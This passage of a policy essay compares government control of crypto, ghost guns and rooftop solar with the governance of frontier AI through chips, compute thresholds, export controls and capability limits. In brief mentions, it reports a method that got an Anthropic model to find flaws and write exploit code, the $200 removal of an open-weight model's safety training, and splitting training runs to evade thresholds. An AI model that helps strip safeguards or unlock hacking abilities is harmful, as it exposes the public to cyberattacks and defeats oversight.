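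A government therefore can't tell from the share of use that goes through hosts how much misuse it could prevent by placing duties on them. Even if hosts handled 99 percent of requests, the remaining 1 percent could include the people with the strongest reasons to avoid supervision. Some of them could also wait for models that need less hardware. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a group that can't afford the eight data-center chips needed to run a model today could run one with similar test scores on a single gaming chip in about a year.

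## What central points of control let governments do

Governments have already tried to control cryptocurrency, 3D-printed guns and home solar. Their record is a first test of the premise that a public authority can govern a technology that only a few parties hold.

Whether a rule works well enough depends on what the authority wants to achieve. Sometimes the authority only needs to change what most people do. A tax office that collects 95 percent of what people owe is doing well. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from doing something even once, stopping 95 percent of attempts may not be nearly enough. If a rule stops each attempt with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all of *n* attempts is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60 percent for 10 attempts and 0.6 percent for 100.

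### Exchanges and frozen coins

Governments can give orders to bitcoin exchanges, which have head offices, even though Bitcoin itself has none. In the United States and most other rich countries, an exchange must register, verify its customers' identities, check them against sanctions lists and report suspicious transfers. These rules also help investigators trace coins held outside exchanges, because bitcoin's payment record is public. If a thief moves stolen coins through ten addresses and then sells them on an exchange, investigators can follow the coins without the exchange's help, then ask it who owns the account they ended up in.

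Operating from abroad gives an exchange limited protection from American law if it wants American customers. Binance, the largest exchange, long said that it had no headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

Stablecoins allow more direct control. A stablecoin is a program that keeps a list of balances, and the largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address on the list. The program then rejects transfers from that address, even if the owner has the secret key. Nobody can do this to bitcoin or ether, Ethereum's own currency, because they have no issuer. People can avoid exchanges by trading directly with each other, but few do.

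### The Tornado Cash sanctions

In 2022 the US government tried to restrict a service that worked without an intermediary company. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users pay a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and keep a secret code. Later they withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving that they know one of the codes, without revealing which. If 500 people have paid in, an observer can't easily tell whose money is coming out. The developers had given up the power to change or stop the pools.

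On August 8, 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that it had helped launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The program kept running, but most people stopped using it. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transactions fell by about 72 percent. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found a drop of more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains. On Ethereum, weekly deposits and withdrawals fell from about 6,000 to a few hundred.

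The two studies differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances rose above their earlier level in all but the largest pool, while Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months. This may be partly because one deposit in the largest pool is worth 1,000 deposits in the smallest, so the largest pool can dominate the total.

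The sanctions also put pressure on Ethereum's specialist block builders and on relays, the services that pass their blocks to whoever has the next turn to add one. According to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023), relays that said they followed the sanctions at first supplied more than 80 percent of these blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 80 percent of all blocks left out a payment, its average wait would be

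12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 seconds.

The actual delay was shorter, partly because relays whose operators had promised to comply let some of the sanctioned transactions through. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) measured a median wait of 14.9 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.9 for ordinary ones.

Some builders may have been waiting to see whether the sanctions were legal. When a federal court upheld them in August 2023, several large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash payments. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included these payments. Those blocks earned lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders who refused to comply did so on principle. As with bitcoin, losing the two main builders would only have delayed the payments, as long as someone else still accepted them.

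An appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. As Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains, the court held that a program nobody can alter is not the "property" of a foreign person or entity, so the Treasury had no power to block it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025. Tornado Cash's lack of an owner defeated the sanctions in court, but it had not stopped users from leaving.

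### China's mining ban

China's government ordered a crackdown on bitcoin mining in May 2021, and provincial authorities closed most of the large mines within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from data supplied by pools, put China's share of mining power at 46 percent in April and zero in July. Worldwide mining power fell by about half from its peak in May. On July 3 bitcoin's software cut the mining difficulty by 28 percent, the largest reduction ever, and by December the total had recovered.

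Many of the machines went abroad. Between April and August, the American share rose from 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity and cut off miners in early 2022, so some had to move again.

Mining also continued inside China. Cambridge estimated that China had 22 percent of the world's mining power in September 2021, which suggests that many miners had hidden their location in July rather than stopped. By early 2026 China's share was about 12 percent, but of a much larger total. In April 2021 its miners made about 74 quintillion attempts a second (46 percent of roughly 160 quintillion), and 12 percent of the mid-2026 total would be about 111 quintillion. Newer machines need much less electricity per attempt, so the Chinese industry probably uses less power than before the ban. It also no longer has close to half of the world's mining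 power. The ban therefore did achieve something for a government worried about energy use and financial risk, but it had almost no lasting effect on whether people elsewhere could use bitcoin.

### Gun kits and printed guns

"Ghost guns" are homemade firearms without serial numbers. Most of the ones American police recover were built from nearly complete kits, but people also print parts at home from downloaded files. Governments have had much more success controlling the kits.

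Since August 2022, a federal rule has treated these kits as firearms, so sellers must add serial numbers and run background checks. According to The Trace (2024), one company, Polymer80, made more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns that police found at crime scenes from 2017 to 2021, which is a Nakamoto coefficient of 1. Lawsuits and the new rule effectively put it out of business in 2024. California police recovered 23 percent fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021, a much steeper decline than for other crime guns. In cities that supplied data to Everytown (2025), a gun control group, recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell 43 percent between 2022 and 2024.

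Recoveries of printed guns rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024 across 20 cities that Everytown tracked, according to Michigan Public (2025), though part of the increase may be because police got better at recognizing them. In New York City, police seized 199 ghost guns of all kinds in 2026 through August 10, down from 304 in the same part of 2024, but they were still finding more printed ones, according to Kriegstein (2026), *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*. Ghost guns made up about 6 percent of all guns seized in the city in 2026.

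U.S. states have tried to restrict 3D-printed guns by regulating the files, the printers and the people who make the guns. At least eight states ban the guns outright, according to Everytown's count in States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. Prosecutors can bring charges under these bans after police find a gun, but police can't easily see what people print at home.

In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, a Texas company that published gun designs online. The company took the files down and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. The state then made it a crime to send such files to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's license. Defense Distributed now screens out state residents who lack a federal firearms license but still serves other Americans, according to the appeals court opinion that rejected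 its free-speech challenge (Krause, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The law changed the behavior of a company with a known name and address, but New Jersey can't recall the copies that people already have.

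Regulating printers is the newest approach. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney asked a Chinese manufacturer to install software that would block common gun parts. A New York law of May 2026 would require such software on printers sold in the state, except those sold to licensed gunsmiths who get permission. The software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and block any match. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a working group about 15 months to meet and recommend standards, and officials another nine months to write the rules. The ban on selling printers without the software starts a year after that, in about 2029. If the group decides that blocking isn't technically feasible, officials don't have to write any rules.

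California's law, signed in September 2026, is weaker. An earlier version of the bill would have had the state write its own standards and ban the sale of noncompliant printers from December 2029. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that the final law depends on the standards body ASTM International publishing a standard. If ASTM hasn't done so by July 2029, the state can stop checking.

Neither law has taken effect, so their results are unknown. The head of a printing trade association supports both measures but says in Lieb's *‘It’s not going to work’* (2026) that criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere. Blocking harmless objects is another problem. If one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else, then in a million jobs it would stop 95 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects.

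Printer production is concentrated enough for such a law to reach most new machines. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* expects the two states' combined market to push manufacturers to add the software everywhere. But millions of people already own printers without the software, and others can build a printer from open designs.

### Switching off home solar

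Australia's rooftop solar panels belong to millions of households, but the authorities can switch off a growing number of them. On a mild, sunny day, these panels can meet so much of the demand that too few large power stations stay running to keep the grid stable. The national grid operator, AEMO, can then tell local network companies to signal household systems over the internet to send less power to the grid or stop generating. The NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism* lists four other states that had such a system before New South Wales began phasing in its own in November 2026. AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* lists a use of these controls in South Australia on March 14, 2021.

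This control is possible because households need permission to connect to the grid. In New South Wales, an installer has to pass an on-site test showing that the system can respond to remote signals, according to NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026). The owner could disconnect the internet afterward, but under South Australia's flexible-export scheme they would lose money, because a system that loses contact can send only a little power to the grid.

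The grid operator can prevent an overload without controlling every household's solar panels. The Victorian Government's *Requirements for Distributed Solar* covers only new, upgraded and replacement systems, so many older ones will stay exempt for years. Suppose rooftops are generating 3,000 megawatts and the operator must cut 1,000. If half of that output comes from systems too old to control and a tenth of the rest fails to respond, the operator can still cut 1,350 megawatts. The operator can't control households that leave the grid, but their panels can't overload it.

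### How much depends on an intermediary

| Measure | Who had to act | Effect on ordinary use | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange and stablecoin rules | Exchanges and issuers | Most customers identify themselves | Direct trades and coins without an issuer |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | Users and block builders | Down 72 to more than 90 percent | Users willing to ignore the sanctions |
| China's mining ban | Mine owners | Most large mines closed | Hidden mines and mines abroad |
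| Federal rule on gun kits | Kit sellers | Fewer kit guns at crime scenes | Printed guns |
| New Jersey's file law | Publishers | A well-known publisher screens out residents | Existing copies |
| Australia's solar rules | Installers and network companies | New systems accept remote signals | Older systems and off-grid homes |

In most of these cases, governments influenced ordinary users through a company that could not easily hide and had something to lose. They had much less power over people willing to do without that company, or over equipment that its owners could ship abroad. Similarly, after copyright owners shut down Napster, file sharing continued on networks without a central index.

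Tornado Cash is the strongest counterexample, because the sanctions drove away most users even though no company could refuse them service. Exchanges probably explain some of this, since users would eventually want to sell the coins they withdrew from the pools, and an exchange might freeze coins with that history. Cristodaro and colleagues had data for three months after the sanctions ended, and use hardly recovered in that time. People may still have feared legal trouble, because one founder remained under separate sanctions related to North Korea, according to DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. Some users may have switched to copies of the program or other services, which the study didn't count.

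The more committed users did not all leave. Hackers linked to North Korea had moved to Sinbad, a similar service whose operators held customers' coins. American and European authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023, and within months the analytics firm Elliptic reported that the hackers were using Tornado Cash again. The sanctions had still made it less useful to them, because it hides each user among the other people in the pool, and fewer people were now using it. Reducing ordinary use can therefore hinder a determined minority that relies on other users to hide, which people who print guns do not.

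## Whether concentrated frontier AI can be governed

The federal rule on gun kits worked because one company made most of them and could not easily hide. The leading AI developers are just as easy to find, but a government needs more than that to see what they are doing, set conditions on it and stop it. The activity has to be visible, depend on an input that the government can withhold, and happen where the government's orders apply. The government must also be willing to act and know how. The table gives a rough judgment of how far AI meets these conditions, except for the government's willingness and knowledge.

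| Condition | Training frontier models | Publishing strong open-weight models | Running a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, three leading developers | Yes, about five developers | No |
| Visible activity | Largely, because of the data centers | Yes, but only once the weights are out | Only at large hosts |
| Input to withhold | Chips | Chips, and access to stronger models | Chips, though anyone can rent enough |
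| Jurisdiction | Mostly the United States | Mostly China | Every country |

### Why chips are the easiest input to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for regulating AI through compute because chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, can't be freely copied. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and officials can count them and measure their speed. Few companies make these chips, so a rule has to bind only a handful of suppliers. It could also leave almost everyone else alone, because data-center AI chips were about 1 in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022.

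A government could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep a register of who owns the chips, or deny chips to developers that break safety rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries that regulate their frontier developers and accept international monitoring be allowed to import advanced chips. He borrows the idea from nuclear treaties and notes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have only one to three.

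Belfield's plan assumes that developers will keep improving their models mainly by using more compute, and he expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars. He acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less attractive. Kaplan's figures suggest that such improvements are happening, since most of Anthropic's recent models were trained in runs that hundreds of companies could afford. Cutting off developers' access to new chips would still slow their research, because their experiments need enormous numbers of chips, but it would do little to stop their work quickly, because they would keep the chips they already own.

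### What compute thresholds miss

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield explains that governments chose training compute as a proxy for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after training.

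Biden's threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate puts the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 below the European threshold as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶. This would reduce paperwork, but it would also exempt most of Anthropic's current models. A fixed threshold misses more each year, too. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, one that first takes 10²⁶ operations will take only 10²⁵ after

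log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.3 years.

Specialized models can be dangerous with far less compute. Biden's order therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, since such models might help someone design a weapon. But Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, was trained with fewer operations than that.

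A developer could also evade a threshold by splitting up its training run, much as some people break a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's report. If it divided 10²⁶ operations equally among 11 cloud companies, each would see about 9 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for exchanges of data between the parts, but the cloud companies would have to share their records, and the exchanges can be infrequent. During the INTELLECT-1 run, they happened only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues still expect controls on chip sales to matter, because splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs.

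Ansari finds that the European, American and British systems have all relied on developers to report their own compute. A meter built into each chip could check these reports, but would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. That is 5.5 to 8 years, while open-weight developers now catch up with a closed model in months.

Some of these problems would disappear if regulators counted a company's total compute instead of the compute in each training run. Anthropic uses so much compute that it would be over any sensible limit however efficient its training became. Officials would still have to test its models to find out which were dangerous, and the rule would not cover smaller developers that had learned to train similar models with less compute.

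### What governments did in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

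A single order was enough because Anthropic controlled access to the models and had a large American business to protect. It is less clear whether the order prevented any harm. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same code. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which the method unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew Fable 5 for more than two weeks over something people could already do with a Chinese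 model that it could not withdraw.

Later in June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad release in early July. An executive order of June 2 had promised only a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that developers could hardly refuse a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

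The government was therefore willing to act, but its legal authority and expertise were in doubt. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. The framework was still unpublished in October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" (quoted in PYMNTS).

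Washington was much more lenient with open-weight models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House's science director alleged that the company had trained it on Anthropic's models, according to CEPA, a foreign policy research group. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed organization without a license. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 companies and organizations that signed a letter opposing broad or premature restrictions. The administration then backed off for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

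The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* reports that in August the White House told American developers its safety tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any developer of these models on the Entity List over distillation. The government was therefore testing models it could still withdraw while exempting Chinese open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw.

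A ban would probably have reduced ordinary use by stopping American hosts from offering the models. It could not have removed the copies people already had, and it might not have survived in court. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) says it is also unclear whether weights count as protected speech. Defense Distributed's free-speech argument about its gun files has so far failed.

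China could do more, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is realistic, since no government can recall published weights. The simpler licensing suggests China wants its companies to keep publishing, though licensing might also let officials stop a particular release.

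Moonshot itself took the most direct step to limit what people could do with an open-weight model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

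People who download the weights may also be able to train some of the missing ability back in. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models with one chip and $200. Adding knowledge that a model never learned is probably harder, but a group with its own collection of attack code could try.

### Prevention, preparation and openness

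People who want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would restrict chips and keep the most capable models' weights secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open-weight releases are permanent, and Khawam argues that export controls can therefore work only at the right points in the process.

Chip controls can certainly buy time. Suppose they cut a follower's compute to 1/*n* of what it would have had. If better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year, the follower makes up the loss in

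log(*n*) ÷ log(6) years.

Halving the follower's compute delays it by nearly 5 months, and cutting it to a tenth delays it by 15 months. Either delay would add substantially to the present lag of several months. But this assumes the follower trains its model without help, and distillation may let it catch up much sooner. Zhou reports that Anthropic responded to distillation in October with measures that included preventing users from altering the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

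Delay is not enough if a single group could do enormous harm. Suppose five developers can publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refraining. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If falling costs raise the number of capable developers to 20, the chance drops to 12 percent.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that controls of this kind can last. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that they would have to become more and more intrusive as a capability got cheaper. She would focus on preparing society's defenses during "adaptation buffers", her term for the periods between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

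Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organizations early access to the Mythos models so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools.

The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, 41 percent are still vulnerable after four months and 21 percent after seven. Those three extra months would about halve the number of targets, which would prevent a lot of ordinary crime, but an attacker who needs only one vulnerable hospital would still find one. A buffer helps less against biological weapons, because governments would probably need years to build up vaccine production or get every supplier of DNA to screen its orders.

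Supporters of open development think concentrated power is the greater danger. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. It was answering Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and that a world dominated by open-weight models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

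Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier do limit what a leading company can do to its customers. If it raises prices or cuts customers off, they can switch to something almost as good. Open-weight models offer less protection against a company or government that uses the best model before anyone else has it. Training also remains concentrated, because few companies make the strongest open models.

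Openness helps against harms that one group could cause if defenders can use the same models as quickly and effectively as attackers. This may be true of software, because developers can search their code for flaws before releasing it. Openness would be a poor defense against a pathogen that was much easier to make than to treat.

Some proposals would restrict open-weight models without banning them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. This requirement would affect cloud companies, hosts and most businesses, and so most ordinary use. But a group that downloaded the weights from abroad and ran them on its own chips could ignore it.

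### Capture and abuse

Governing a few large companies may be harder than finding them, since they could use their power to escape regulation or shape it in their favor. In June 2026, however, Anthropic obeyed an order that took its newest models off the market.

Lobbying worked better for the industry. Techdirt quotes reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to impose tighter restrictions, which might cement the two companies' lead. The executives quietly built a case for open models, and the administration held off. The Decoder points out that most of the companies behind the letter had business interests in open models, so the lack of restrictions also favored a group of large companies. Having only a few companies to regulate lets a government act with a few orders, but it also makes it easy for those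 companies to organize against regulation.

A government short of experts may come to depend on the companies it regulates. After the June controls, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide compute for government testing. This should make the tests better informed, but officials may find it awkward to fail a model when they rely on its developer's staff and compute.

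Officials could also abuse their control over the developers. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened, but the framework's secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect. Sastry and colleagues add that an attacker could take over a system built to switch chips off remotely.

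The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This seems better than the current arrangement, because the government could still act within days but would have to justify itself afterward.

### Agreeing on a limit

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law even if their motives are good. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

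Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal limit set by the government would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors.

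On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. As The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains, they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

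perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity.

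Another difficulty is that perplexity may have little room left to fall. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1.72 for a frontier model in 2026, close to the floor of 1.7. Perplexity could then fall by only about 2 percent more, so all future limits would have to fit within that range, where small differences in the test could decide whether a model passed. The formula is approximate, but any measure with a floor becomes less useful as models approach it.

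A limit would also have to bind the companies just behind the leaders. If the American developers stopped at an agreed level, open-weight developers four months behind would soon reach it. They might then slow down, because they could no longer learn from stronger models, but an agreement among American companies would not oblige them to stop. Most of these developers are in China, so an effective limit would probably need the Chinese government's support.
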